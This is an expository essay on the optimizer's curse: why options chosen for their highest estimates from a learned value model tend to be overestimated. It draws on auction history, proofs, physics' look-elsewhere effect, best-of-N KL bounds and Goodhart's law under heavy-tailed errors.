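# Why optimisers pick overestimated options: the winner's curse in search over a learned value model

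## The basic result: the option with the highest estimate is usually overestimated

Someone who estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate will on average get less than that estimate, even if the estimates are neither too high nor too low as a group. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. It happens because some estimates are too high and others too low, and the ones that are too high are more likely to rank first.

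Many AI systems choose this way, using a learned function called a value model to estimate how good each option is. The options might be films, chess moves, answers to a question or plans. A streaming service, for example, uses a subscriber's past ratings to fit a function that predicts how many stars she would give each film she hasn't seen, and it puts the film with the highest prediction at the top of her screen. V is the number of stars she would really give a film, U is the prediction, and X = U − V is the error. If she would give a film 4.0 stars and the service predicts 4.6, the error is 0.6.

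Search is any process that selects options for their high estimates, and ranking the catalogue is a simple example. A chess program searches by looking ahead through a tree of moves. Other programs adjust one option step by step in whatever direction raises U, or train a second model to produce options that score well. The simplest method for language models is best-of-N, in which the model writes N answers to one question, a value model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Each of these methods looks for a high U, which can come from a high V or a high X, since U = V + X.

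Two quantities describe how such a choice turns out. Disappointment is the estimated value of the chosen option minus its true value, which is the chosen option's error X. Regret is the true value of the best available option minus the true value of the chosen one. If a subscriber watches a film with a predicted rating of 4.6 and finds it worth 4.0, her disappointment is 0.6. If she would have given the best film in the catalogue 4.3, her regret is 0.3. She knows her disappointment after watching the film, but she may never learn her regret.

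Smith and Winkler use "true value" to mean the expected value an analyst would calculate with unlimited time, money and computing power. Their example is a $50,000 consulting study that estimates a quantity that might cost millions to work out properly. The actual outcome also depends on luck, so a good plan can still end badly. Luck averages out over many decisions, but the disappointment that comes from choosing the highest estimate does not.

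### From oil leases to decision analysis

The idea came from the oil industry. In 1971 Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at Atlantic Richfield, tried to explain why oil companies had earned so little on the Gulf of Mexico drilling rights they had bought in sealed-bid auctions. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988), a survey of the subject, quotes their conclusion that, leaving out the years before 1950, the Gulf had paid "something less than the local credit union". They argued that a tract holds the same oil whoever drills it, but each company has only its own experts' estimate of how much. The company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most, so companies tend to win the tracts they have overvalued and lose the ones they have undervalued. Their estimates for the tracts they win therefore tend to be too high, even if their estimates for all tracts are right on average. A formal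 model in *On Competitive Bidding* (1975) supported the hypothesis and extended it well beyond oil.

This is the winner's curse, and Thaler distinguishes two versions of it. In the harsher one, the winner pays more than the tract is worth and loses money. In the milder one, the tract is worth less than the experts estimated, but the winner may still make a profit. The milder version is disappointment in the sense defined above.

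Studies of the leases disagree about whether the bidders lost money. Thaler cites an analysis by Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen of 1,223 Gulf leases issued between 1954 and 1969, which found an average loss of $192,128 per lease in present value, with 62% of the leases dry. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau studied the same sales with a lower discount rate and different price assumptions, and concluded that the firms would have made money. Even so, 12 of the 18 most active bidders in their data would have earned more by scaling down all their bids. For the median firm of the 18, the most profitable reduction was about a third. This fits a winner's curse, but overconfidence about oil would produce much the same pattern.

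An experiment by Bazerman and Samuelson, which Thaler also describes, is harder to explain in other ways. They ran 48 sealed-bid auctions among MBA students at Boston University, selling jars of coins and similar objects worth $8 each. The students guessed a value of $5.13 on average, but the winning bids averaged $10.01, so the average winner lost $2.01. Selecting the highest bid more than offset the students' tendency to guess almost $3 too low.

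The effect also occurs without rival bidders, as other writers soon found. K. C. Brown published a note in 1974 on the apparent bias in revenue estimates for capital investment projects: a firm adopts the projects that look good on paper, so the adopted projects are worse than they look. In 1984, Harrison and March wrote about "postdecision surprise", the gap between what a decision-maker gets and what was estimated. *The Optimizer's Curse* cites both, and adds to them by isolating the effect for a single decision-maker, proving it in general and showing that it can be large. The effect is now part of AI teaching too. The online essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* takes its explanation from the 2009 edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*.

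A subscriber choosing a film on a streaming service differs from a company bidding for an oil tract in several ways. The auction has many estimators and one item, while the streaming service has one estimator and thousands of items. The bidder has to consider what rivals will do and what price to pay, but the subscriber does not. The tract is worth the same whichever company wins it, so no company can pick the wrong tract by winning. The films differ in true value, so the subscriber can pick the wrong one. Regret therefore arises only when the options differ in true value. Mathematically, the common-value auction is the special case in which all the true values are equal.

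### The proof

Let c be the chosen option and b the truly best option. The true values are fixed, the errors are random, and E[·] is the average over the errors. Suppose each estimate is unbiased, meaning that E[U(i)] = V(i) for every option i.

First, the chosen option c has the highest estimate, so U(c) ≥ U(b) whatever the errors are. Averaging both sides gives E[U(c)] ≥ E[U(b)], and E[U(b)] = V(b) because the estimate of b is unbiased. So, on average, the highest estimate is at least as high as the true value of the best option.

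Second, no option is truly better than b. Whichever option the search picks, V(b) ≥ V(c), and so V(b) ≥ E[V(c)]. Put together:

E[U(c)] ≥ V(b) ≥ E[V(c)]

The distance between the two ends of this chain is the expected disappointment, and V(b) divides it in two:

E[U(c) − V(c)] = (E[U(c)] − V(b)) + (V(b) − E[V(c)])

The first bracket is how much the top estimate exceeds the value of the best option. The second is the expected regret. Neither can be negative, so expected disappointment cannot be either. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives an equivalent proof, but uses "regret" to mean disappointment.

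In an example with two films, the subscriber would give film A 4.0 stars and film B 3.5. The service's prediction for each film is exactly one star too high or too low, with equal chance, and the two errors are independent.

- Half the time A's error is upward. The service predicts 5.0 for A, A wins, and she is disappointed by one star.
- A quarter of the time A's error is downward and B's is upward. B wins with a prediction of 4.5, against 3.0 for A. She is again disappointed by one star, and she has missed the better film, at a regret of half a star.
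- In the remaining quarter both errors are downward. A wins with a prediction of 3.0, and she is pleasantly surprised by one star.

Her average disappointment of half a star is the sum of two parts. The top prediction averages 4.375 stars, which is 0.375 above the best film's true rating, and her regret averages 0.125.

Each option's estimate can be unbiased while the estimate for the chosen option, c, is biased, because c is not a fixed option. The errors average zero for film A, and also for film B. But the film with the highest estimate differs from one occasion to another, and the errors affect which film it is. Thaler makes the same point about bidders, who have to distinguish an item's value given their own information from its value given that they have also won.

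The proof makes no assumption about the shape of the errors, which can differ in size between options or be related to one another. It needs unbiasedness only for the estimate of the best option. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) states that average disappointment is positive unless the search picks the truly best option every time.

In the proof, an "unbiased" estimate is correct on average over repetitions with fresh errors. For a learned value model like the streaming service's, each repetition would mean retraining on a different sample of ratings. In practice, the service uses the same trained model for a while. The error on each film stays fixed during that time, so a subscriber who returns to the same catalogue finds the same overrated film at the top.

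A fixed model whose errors average zero across the catalogue also meets only a weaker condition than the proof requires. It could overrate every horror film and underrate every comedy. If her favourite film is a comedy, the first step of the proof fails, and the top prediction may be too low. If the errors are unrelated to the true values, the proof still holds, but the average is now taken over the possible ways of assigning the errors to the films.

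### Three options

Smith and Winkler begin with three options that all have a true value of zero. The estimates are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, and since that option is worth zero, the expected disappointment is also 0.85. The expected disappointment grows in proportion to the standard deviation of the errors. If the predictions for three equally good films had a standard deviation of 0.6 stars, the highest would be about half a star too high on average.

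Ben-Haim's notes show where the figure comes from. Let F(v) be the probability that a single estimate falls below a number v. The highest of three estimates falls below v only if all three do, which has probability F(v)³. Differentiating gives the density of the highest estimate, which is 3F(v)² times the density of a single one. This factor is greater than one wherever F(v) exceeds about 0.58, which for these errors means v above roughly 0.2. Taking the maximum therefore moves probability from below that point to above it, and the mean of the highest estimate is 3/(2√π), or 0.846.

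The top estimate in this example is too low only if all three errors are negative, which happens one time in eight, so the winning option is usually overestimated. Overestimation becomes more likely with more candidates. *The Winner's Curse and Linkage*, a textbook section on auctions, gives the chance as 97% for the highest of five estimates of one item. The size of the overestimate also grows with the number of candidates, but at a diminishing rate.

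Smith and Winkler call equal true values the worst case, in a sense, because even perfect estimates could not tell the options apart. They then give the options true values of −Δ, 0 and +Δ without changing the errors. As Δ grows, the best option is chosen more often and disappointment shrinks.

The figures they printed for this example in 2006 were wrong. Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants drew their attention to the problem, and Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, traced it to an error in their simulation and issued a new table. Some of its rows, with Δ and disappointment measured in standard deviations of the error:

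| Δ | Best option chosen | Disappointment as printed in 2006 | Corrected disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.00 | 0.07 |

(These values are simulated; a direct calculation for Δ = 3 gives about 0.06.) The old numbers are still in circulation, and Ben-Haim's notes reproduce them twelve years after they were withdrawn. The 2006 figures make overestimation look negligible for a chooser who finds the best option 92% of the time, but on the corrected figures that chooser still overestimates by a fifth of a standard deviation.

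Smith and Winkler do not say what was wrong with the simulation, but the old column matches the first bracket of the proof, which is the overshoot of the top estimate above the best true value. If the old column measured only that overshoot, it left out the regret, which is the difference between the two columns. At Δ = 1, the disappointment of 0.54 consists of 0.22 of overshoot and 0.32 of regret. At Δ = 2, the overshoot is 0.05 and the regret is 0.16. When the options are far apart, most of the disappointment therefore comes from the rare occasions when an inferior option is overestimated enough to be chosen.

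Regret is zero when the options are all equal, because no choice can be wrong. As the options separate, regret in the full table rises to a peak of about a third of a standard deviation near Δ = 0.8, then declines. It rises and then falls because wider separation makes mistakes larger but less frequent.

All these figures assume independent errors, but real estimates often share a source of error. Smith and Winkler mention a company that compares several ways of drilling an oil field, with every valuation based on the same estimate of the oil in place. They also consider two options of equal value, each with an estimate that is equally likely to be high or low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is high 75% of the time, and the winner is overestimated by half the fixed amount on average. If the errors always go the same way, both estimates are high half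 the time and low the other half, so the winner is not overestimated on average. An error common to every option gives none of them an advantage. Errors that always go opposite ways are the worst for the chooser, because one option is always overestimated. A learned value model produces all its estimates with one function, so the correlation between its errors depends on the form of that function.

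### A wrong estimate and a wrong choice

Picking the option with the highest estimate can still make sense, even though that estimate is usually too high. In the example with Δ = 1, the highest estimate averages 1.22, while the chosen option is worth 0.68 on average. The chooser's expectation is far too high, but picking one of the three options at random would yield zero on average, and even a perfect chooser would get only 1.

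Suppose two options have estimates of 4.5 and 4.2, their errors are independent draws from the same normal distribution, and nothing else is known about either. Once one option has come out on top, the chooser should probably reduce both estimates. But the chooser has no reason to treat the options differently except the estimates themselves, and with normal errors a sensible reduction never moves the lower one past the higher. The option at 4.5 is therefore still the better bet. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction to work out how much value to expect from it.

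The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) distinguishes between bad decisions and biased estimates in a July blog post, *The optimizer's curse*. His example is a decision tree in which a case first falls into one of several groups, and the decision-maker then chooses between two options for that group. Picking the option with the higher estimated payoff in each group is the right choice on the available information. But those winning payoffs were selected for being high, so an analyst who reuses them to estimate the value of the whole tree will get a number that is too optimistic. Gelman locates the curse in this naive estimate, and writes that it "is not that the optimizer is making bad decisions". Gelman, Rogard and Lu had published a paper on the problem in 2007, written independently of Smith and Winkler's.

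An inflated estimate does lead to a bad decision when the chooser compares it with something that wasn't selected the same way. Suppose the subscriber with the two films could have dinner with a friend instead, and knows from long experience that this is worth 4.2 stars to her. Neither film is worth that much, but the top prediction is 5.0 or 4.5 in three cases out of four, and in those cases she stays in. The service has ranked the films as well as its information allows, but she mistakenly compares the winner's raw score with a figure she already knew to be accurate. A company makes the same mistake when it approves its best-looking project because the estimate clears a fixed cost of capital, as does a program that stops searching when an option's score passes a set threshold.

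The ranking becomes unreliable when some estimates have larger errors than others. If a service has plenty of data on one film and almost none on another, its prediction for the film with little data is more likely to be extreme. A film ranked second on plenty of data may then be a better choice than one ranked first on very little. Heavy-tailed errors, which are extreme more often than errors that follow a bell curve, can make the ranking unreliable even when every option's error has the same distribution, because an exceptionally high estimate may be better evidence of a huge error than of a high value.

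## How the overestimate grows with the number of options searched

With three equally good options and normal errors, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. Most searches compare many more options. A streaming service ranks thousands of films, and a chess program may look at millions of positions before it moves.

### The largest of n errors

Suppose n options have the same true value, and the errors in their estimates are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The search picks the option with the largest error, so the expected overestimate is the expected maximum of the n errors.

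| Options searched (n) | Expected largest error | Upper bound σ√(2 ln n) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85σ | 1.48σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 2.15σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 3.03σ |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ | 3.72σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86σ | 5.26σ |

If σ is 0.6 stars, the top film of 10 equally good ones is overrated by 0.9 stars on average, the top film of 1,000 by 1.9 stars, and the top film of a million by 2.9.

The bound in the last column has a short proof, which *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) sets out. Let M be the largest of the errors X₁, …, Xₙ, and let t be any positive number. The exponential function curves upward, so e^(tE[M]) ≤ E[e^(tM)], a case of Jensen's inequality. The largest of n positive numbers is no bigger than their sum, so E[e^(tM)] is at most the sum of the n averages E[e^(tXᵢ)]. For a normal error each of these averages equals e^(t²σ²/2). Therefore

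e^(tE[M]) ≤ n e^(t²σ²/2), and so E[M] ≤ (ln n)/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln n)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln n).

The proof does not require the errors to be independent. *Chaos, concentration, and multiple valleys* (2008) shows that they also need not be normal, as long as their tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. Because the bound is so general, it is too high, especially for short lists. Hu and Tang (2026) point out in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that it gives 1.67σ for four options, while the true figure is 1.03σ. For long lists, *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018) gives a correction term that lowers the figure for a million independent errors from 5.26σ to 4.88σ, close to the true 4.86σ.

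The overestimate grows slowly because large normal errors are rare. About one error in 740 exceeds 3σ, one in 32,000 exceeds 4σ, and one in 3.5 million exceeds 5σ. A search that typically finds one error above 3σ must therefore become about 40 times larger to find one above 4σ, and another 110 times larger to find one above 5σ. The growth still has no limit, because a normal distribution gives even enormous errors some chance. The expected maximum of n independent normal errors is at least 0.68σ√(ln n). A particular value model may have a ceiling, however. For example, a service that predicts ratings from one to five stars cannot overrate a four-star film by more than one star. With heavy-tailed errors, the overestimate grows faster than the table shows.

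The table covers only the error. If the options also differ in true value, a larger search finds better options as well as larger errors.

### The look-elsewhere effect

Particle physicists have well-developed methods for the same problem. They look for a new particle by plotting the number of collisions at each mass and searching for a bump, meaning more collisions at some mass than known processes would produce. If theory does not predict the particle's mass, they have to scan a range of masses, and a wide enough range will contain a bump somewhere by chance. They call this the look-elsewhere effect.

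*The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) reviews how physicists deal with this effect. The local p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce an excess at least as large as the one observed at a particular mass. The global p-value is the probability that chance would produce such an excess anywhere in the range of masses searched. For N independent places and a local p-value of p, the global p-value is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.001 and N = 1,000, the probability of finding at least one such excess by chance is 63%.

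In 1968 the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld estimated that his field was producing at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. At that rate, he expected chance alone to produce several 4σ and hundreds of 3σ fluctuations annually, so he advised theorists to wait for nearly 5σ. The convention of requiring 5σ for a discovery goes back to this argument. Human judgement was a poor safeguard against mistaking chance fluctuations for particles. A program called GAME hid an experimenter's real histogram among a hundred simulated ones that contained no particle. The first experimenter to use it judged two simulated histograms significant and dismissed the rest, including his own.

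The trial factor is the global p-value divided by the local one. If the places searched are independent and p is small, it is roughly the number of places. Places are harder to count in a mass scan, because the scan is continuous and neighbouring masses share most of their events. Gross and Vitells (2010), in *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics*, found a fast way to estimate the trial factor in this case. They simulate a small set of experiments with no particle, plot the strength of the evidence against the assumed mass, and count how often the curve rises through a low level. A formula due to the statistician R. B. Davies converts this count into the expected count at any higher level. In their example, 100 simulations gave an average of 4.34 crossings, equivalent to 5.58 independent search regions. The results closely matched those from about a million full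 simulations. Checking a 5σ result by simulation alone would take about ten million.

The trial factor in that example is larger than 5.58, and it rises with the strength of the bump. It is about 22 for a local 3σ bump and 36 for a local 5σ bump. Within each region, the search also picks the mass that best fits the fluctuation, which makes a bump of a given strength more likely to appear by chance.

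In its search for the Higgs boson, the ATLAS experiment at CERN found an excess with a local significance of 5.9σ. After allowing for the range it had searched, from 110 to 600 GeV, it reported a global significance of 5.1σ, which corresponds to a trial factor of about 100. The right trial factor is less settled in other cases. A group that claimed evidence for a new particle near 151 GeV used a factor of 5, but *Comment on "Accumulating Evidence for the Associate Production of a Neutral Scalar"* (2021) calculated about 12, and a common rule of thumb gave about 14. Even when the method of calculation is agreed, the result depends on which searches are included. A student may count one mass range, while the head of the experiment could count every analysis the collaboration has run.

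The same mathematics applies to a value model, because both cases involve the maximum of many noisy numbers, and the size of that maximum depends on how many of the numbers vary independently. But a physicist compares the peak with a fixed threshold and doesn't have to announce anything if the peak falls short, whereas an optimiser acts on the highest estimate, whatever its value. The physicist can therefore reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but subtracting the same amount from every estimate doesn't change which option the optimiser picks.

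When the physicist's chance of a false alarm is small, it rises almost in proportion to the number of places searched, whereas the optimiser's overestimate rises only with √(ln n). In the Higgs search, a hundredfold increase in the chance of a false alarm reduced the signal's significance by 0.8σ. Physicists can also take new data, in which a chance bump will usually disappear, but consulting a trained value model again repeats its error.

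### Errors that options share

The drilling valuations described earlier shared an error, which gave none of them an advantage. Errors can also be partly shared. If every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ, between 0 and 1, each error is the sum of a part common to all the options, with variance ρσ², and an independent part, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². The common part averages zero and cannot change the ranking, so only the independent part contributes to the bias. Its standard deviation is σ√(1 − ρ), so the expected maximum in the table is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). *Maxima and near-maxima of a Gaussian random assignment field* (2020) uses this split to bound the maximum of a large family of correlated variables.

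With ρ = 0.9 the factor is 0.32. A search over 1,000 options then has a bias of 1.02σ, about the same as a search over four independent options. A search over a million has a bias of 1.54σ, the same as for ten independent options. Four and ten are the effective numbers of independent options, meaning how many options with independent errors of the same σ would give the same expected maximum. The bound σ√(2 ln n) suggests n^(1 − ρ) as a quick formula for the effective number, but this gives only 4 for the million options rather than ten, so it is at best a guide to the order of magnitude.

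Hu and Tang measured the shared part of the error in a loop where a language model improves its own instructions. In each round, the model writes four new versions of its current instruction. The loop scores each version on a small set of questions and keeps the best one if it beats the current instruction. The score on the small set is the estimate, and accuracy on 600 other questions stands in for the true value. The four versions share much of their error because they are scored on the same questions and compared with the same current instruction. The part specific to each version made up 44% to 60% of the noise variance, so ρ was between 0.40 and 0.56. The bias from choosing among the four is therefore 66% to 77% of what independent errors would produce.

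A shared error cancels only among the options that share it. If the current instruction did well on the small set by luck, the measured gain of every new version is too low by the amount of that luck. Hu and Tang suggest that a loop reusing the same questions could therefore hold on to a lucky instruction. They call this lock-in, though their data do not isolate it as a cause.

Negatively correlated errors increase the bias, as the earlier example of two options showed. But if every pair among n errors has the same correlation, that correlation cannot be lower than −1/(n − 1), so the increase is slight when n is large. For a long list of normal errors with a given σ, independent errors produce close to the largest possible bias.

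### Continuous search spaces

A dial on a machine has infinitely many settings, so n no longer measures the size of the search. But the errors at two very close settings are almost the same, so including both adds little to the overestimate. We can therefore measure the search by counting neighbourhoods of similar options instead.

The distance between two options here is the standard deviation of the difference between their errors. Options whose errors always move together are at distance zero and count as one. The covering number for a distance ε is the smallest number of representative options needed to put every option in the space within ε of at least one of them. Replacing n with the covering number in σ√(2 ln n) gives a bound on the expected largest error among the representatives. The search may find a slightly larger error at an option near one of them.

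Suppose a dial has a range of 100 units, and errors at settings r units apart have correlation e^(−r²/2), which is 0.88 at half a unit, 0.61 at one unit and 0.01 at three. If the range is divided into 100 one-unit intervals, every setting is within half a unit of the middle of its interval. Half a unit corresponds to a distance of less than 0.5σ, so the covering number for 0.5σ is at most 100. A search over 100 independent options would have a bias of 2.51σ. The expected maximum over the whole dial is about 2.55σ by Davies's formula, so its infinitely many settings behave like slightly more than 100 independent options.

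The gain within a neighbourhood stays finite even though the neighbourhood contains infinitely many options. *The Log S-fBM model* (2026) proves this for an interval by halving it repeatedly. Each halving doubles the number of pieces, but it also makes the errors inside each piece alike enough for the total to converge.

Three such dials have 100³, or a million, neighbourhoods, and the bias is roughly 5σ. Each extra dial multiplies the number of neighbourhoods by 100, which adds a constant to the logarithm of that number, so the bias grows roughly as the square root of the number of dials. Physicists use the same reasoning when they estimate a trial factor by dividing the search range by the resolution, which is the width of the bump they are looking for. The equivalent width for a value model is not obvious, because the distance over which the model's errors change depends on its form.

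### Search that never lists its options

Many AI systems choose an option without comparing a list of candidates. Gradient ascent, for example, adjusts a single option step by step. It may evaluate only a few hundred others, but it ends at a peak of U, where the option scores higher than all those near it.

On the dial described above, every setting has the same true value, so the peaks of U are the peaks of the error. These peaks average about 0.7σ, so a single climb from a random setting usually ends far below the highest peak, at 2.55σ. Keeping the best result from many climbs with different starting points gets closer to it. A climb over many dials also tends to go further, because it stops only where no combination of small changes raises U.

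Policy training instead selects options by adjusting the policy, the model that produces them (for example, a language model that writes answers). In each round, the policy produces some outputs, a value model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. The value model scores only a tiny share of the possible outputs, but the finished policy can still concentrate on a kind of output that the value model overrates.

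*How much does your data exploration overfit?* (Russo and Zou, 2015) gives a bound that holds for any method of selection. Let I be the mutual information between the identity of the chosen option and the full set of errors. I is zero if the choice is independent of the errors, and larger the more the choice depends on them. If the errors have mean zero and tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected error of the chosen option is at most σ√(2I).

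When a search picks the highest of n equally good options with independent errors, each option is equally likely to win, so I = ln n and the bound is the usual σ√(2 ln n). If the search instead ranks 1,000 such options and picks at random among the top ten, I falls from ln 1,000 to ln 100, and the bound is the same as for picking the highest of 100. A subscriber who decides in advance to watch a comedy rules out most of the catalogue without adding any bias, because her decision did not depend on the errors. e^I is therefore a reasonable count of the options when a search has no list of them.

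Finding I for a real search is difficult. Physicists have a similar problem when they train a neural network to look for anything unusual in their data. Only a fluctuation shaped like the expected bump can mislead a traditional search, but a flexible network can fit a fluctuation of any shape, anywhere in the data, in a single round of training. Grosso and colleagues call this an implicit look-elsewhere effect. The standard remedy is to retrain the network on many simulated datasets that contain no new physics and measure how strong a signal it finds by chance. This requires a trustworthy simulation of the noise, and the designers of a value model seldom have one for the model's errors.

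### Measuring selection by KL divergence

Language model researchers often use the KL divergence to measure how far selection changes a model's outputs. Suppose the model writes output y with probability p(y), and after selection the user receives it with probability q(y). The KL divergence is the average of ln(q(y)/p(y)) over the outputs the user receives. It is measured in nats and is zero if selection leaves the probabilities unchanged.

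For best-of-N the formula is

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

Suppose outputs never repeat or tie, and let u be the fraction of the model's outputs that score lower than a given one. For a single random output, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of N outputs, u has density N u^(N−1), so the KL divergence of the best-of-N distribution from the model's own is the average of ln N + (N − 1) ln u. Since ln u averages −1/N for the best output, the divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N.

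This gives 0.64 nats for N = 4, 1.4 for N = 10, 3.6 for N = 100 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) went up to N = 60,000, which gives only 10 nats.

KL divergence also limits the overestimate. If the errors of the model's ordinary outputs are normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ, selection cannot raise the average error above σ√(2 KL), by an argument much like the one for the largest of n errors. For N = 1,000 this limit is 3.44σ, which is closer to the true 3.24σ than the 3.72σ from the simpler bound. The limit also applies to trained policies. If a policy's KL divergence from the original model is 6 nats, its outputs are overestimated by at most 3.5σ on average, however it was trained. The limit does not hold when errors are heavy-tailed.

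The actual overestimate may be far below the limit, because a policy can change in ways unrelated to the score. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning required a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N, both to improve the outputs and to overoptimise them. Best-of-N stays close to the original model, and its KL divergence grows with the logarithm of N. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the policy the previous step produced, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

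Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the best-of-N formula for KL divergence, which papers had treated as exact for some years, is only an upper bound. Suppose a model answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability, and the value model prefers "yes". With large N the user almost always receives "yes", but its probability has only doubled, so the KL divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 5.9 nats for N = 1,000 and keeps rising with N. A thousand draws from this model contain only two different options, so the winner's curse is the same as in a search over two options.

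The formula is nearly exact when repeats are unlikely. Beirami and colleagues prove that the gap between the formula and the true value is at most 2N(N − 1) times the probability of the model's most likely output. For N = 1,000, this guarantee is useful only if that probability is far below one in a million. Long essays easily meet this condition, unlike one-word answers. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same upper bound differently.

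### When a large search stays accurate

A search over many options can still have a small bias if its estimates are precise, because the bias is proportional to σ. Going from 1,000 options to a million raises the expected maximum error by half, and cutting σ by a third cancels the increase. When Hu and Tang's loops selected on 16 questions, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on those questions than on others. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Sixteen times as many questions should cut σ to a quarter, and the gap shrank by about that much, though these loops reused their questions over many rounds, which the simple theory does not cover.

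Errors that are mostly shared across options protect a search in the same way, by shrinking the part of σ that differs between them. At ρ = 0.99, the bias for a million options is less than half of σ. The estimates may still be badly wrong, but they are wrong by similar amounts in the same direction, so the options keep their ranking.

The remaining factor that can limit the overestimate is a clear lead for the best option, as in the last rows of the earlier three-option table. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) studies models that compete on scores accumulated over time, and proves that differences in their true quality can only reduce the bias compared with equally good models. Russo and Zou simulated 1,000 options with independent errors, one of them truly better than the rest, and found that the bias fell as its lead grew.

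The lead has to be large, however, because the best option's estimate must exceed even the most overestimated rival's. Against 999 rivals with the same true value as each other, the optimiser picks a best option with a lead of 4σ only 76% of the time, and the average disappointment is still 1.1σ. At a lead of 5σ, it picks the best option 95% of the time, and the disappointment falls to about 0.27σ. With only one rival, a lead of 4σ would make the disappointment negligible. Widening the search can also add options almost as good as the best, which reduces the lead while the largest error grows.

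## How the spread and tails of the errors decide what harder search delivers

When options differ in true value, the winner's high estimate is partly true value and partly error. The proportions depend on how true values and errors are distributed.

### When value and error are both normal

Suppose each option's true value V and error X are independent draws from normal distributions with mean zero and standard deviation one. The estimate U = V + X then has a standard deviation of √2, so the highest of 1,000 estimates averages 3.24 × √2, or about 4.6. V and X have the same distribution, so on average each makes up half of any estimate, and the chosen option's true value averages about 2.3.

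Half of the winning score is error, but a larger search still finds better options. The chosen option's true value averages 1.1 with ten options, 2.3 with 1,000 and 3.4 with a million. If the errors had twice the standard deviation of the true values, only a fifth of the winning score would be true value, but the chosen option's true value would still rise with the number of options.

This is a mild form of Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak version, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong version, in which it does harm. They prove that the tail of the error distribution determines which version applies. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free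 and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, add a benign version, which covers normally distributed values and errors. In this version, the correlation between estimate and true value falls towards zero among options with very high estimates, but true value keeps rising. In the example, the correlation is 0.71 over all options but only about 0.25 among those with estimates above 4.6.

### Errors of unequal size

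Normally distributed errors can do much more damage when some options have larger errors than others. An example from the AI safety literature has ten options, all with unbiased estimates. Five are worth 10, and their errors have a standard deviation of 2. The other five are worth −20, and their errors have a standard deviation of 100.

If the errors are normal and independent, the highest of the five good estimates averages 12.3. A bad option needs an upward error of about 32 to beat that, which is a third of the error's standard deviation, so each bad option has a 37% chance. The chance that all five bad options fall short is 0.63⁵, or just under 10%, so a bad option wins about 90% of the time. The winning estimate averages about 99, but the winner's true value averages −17, which is worse than the average of −5 from picking at random.

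In other cases the failure appears only when the search is large. Suppose someone who wins a raffle can choose one prize from a book worth 10 and n widgets worth 1 each. The errors in her estimates have a standard deviation of 1 for the book and 4 for each widget.

| Widgets (n) | Chance that she picks a widget | Average true value of her choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9.9 |
| 10 | 13% | 8.8 |
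| 100 | 68% | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | over 99% | 1.0 |

Meanwhile, the winning estimate rises from 10.0 with one widget to 14.0 with 1,000. Researchers call it overoptimisation when more search raises the estimate but lowers the true value. It happens here because there are many widgets and their errors are large. If the widgets' errors had a standard deviation of 1, like the book's, the highest estimate among 1,000 widgets would be about 4.2, and she would almost never prefer that widget to the book.

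### Why heavy tails change the outcome

Errors drawn from a single heavy-tailed distribution can also spoil a large search. Thomas and Kwa (2023) explain why in *When is Goodhart catastrophic* by working out how a very high estimate is most likely to arise.

If the true value V and the error X are independent unit normals, an estimate of 6 is about 8,000 times more likely to come from 3 of each than from 6 of one and none of the other. A normal density is proportional to e^(−x²/2), so the joint density contains the factor e^(−9) for the even split and e^(−18) when V or X supplies the whole 6. A high estimate therefore usually contains a good deal of both value and error.

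If both densities instead fall as e^(−√|x|), which is heavy-tailed, a high estimate is almost all value or almost all error. At an estimate of 100, an even split between the two has the factor e^(−14.1), while a single source has e^(−10), which is about 60 times likelier. If V and X have the same distribution, value and error are equally likely to be the source. If V's distribution is half as wide, value is the source about 2% of the time at an estimate of 100, and less than once in 10¹⁷ at an estimate of 10,000. With this narrower V, mild selection still raises true value, but strong selection removes the gain.

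In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove general versions of both outcomes. They model search as picking at random among the options with estimates of at least t, and let t grow. They assume that V and X are independent and that V has a finite mean.

- If V has no upper limit and P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) tends to zero, the average true value of the selected options grows without limit.
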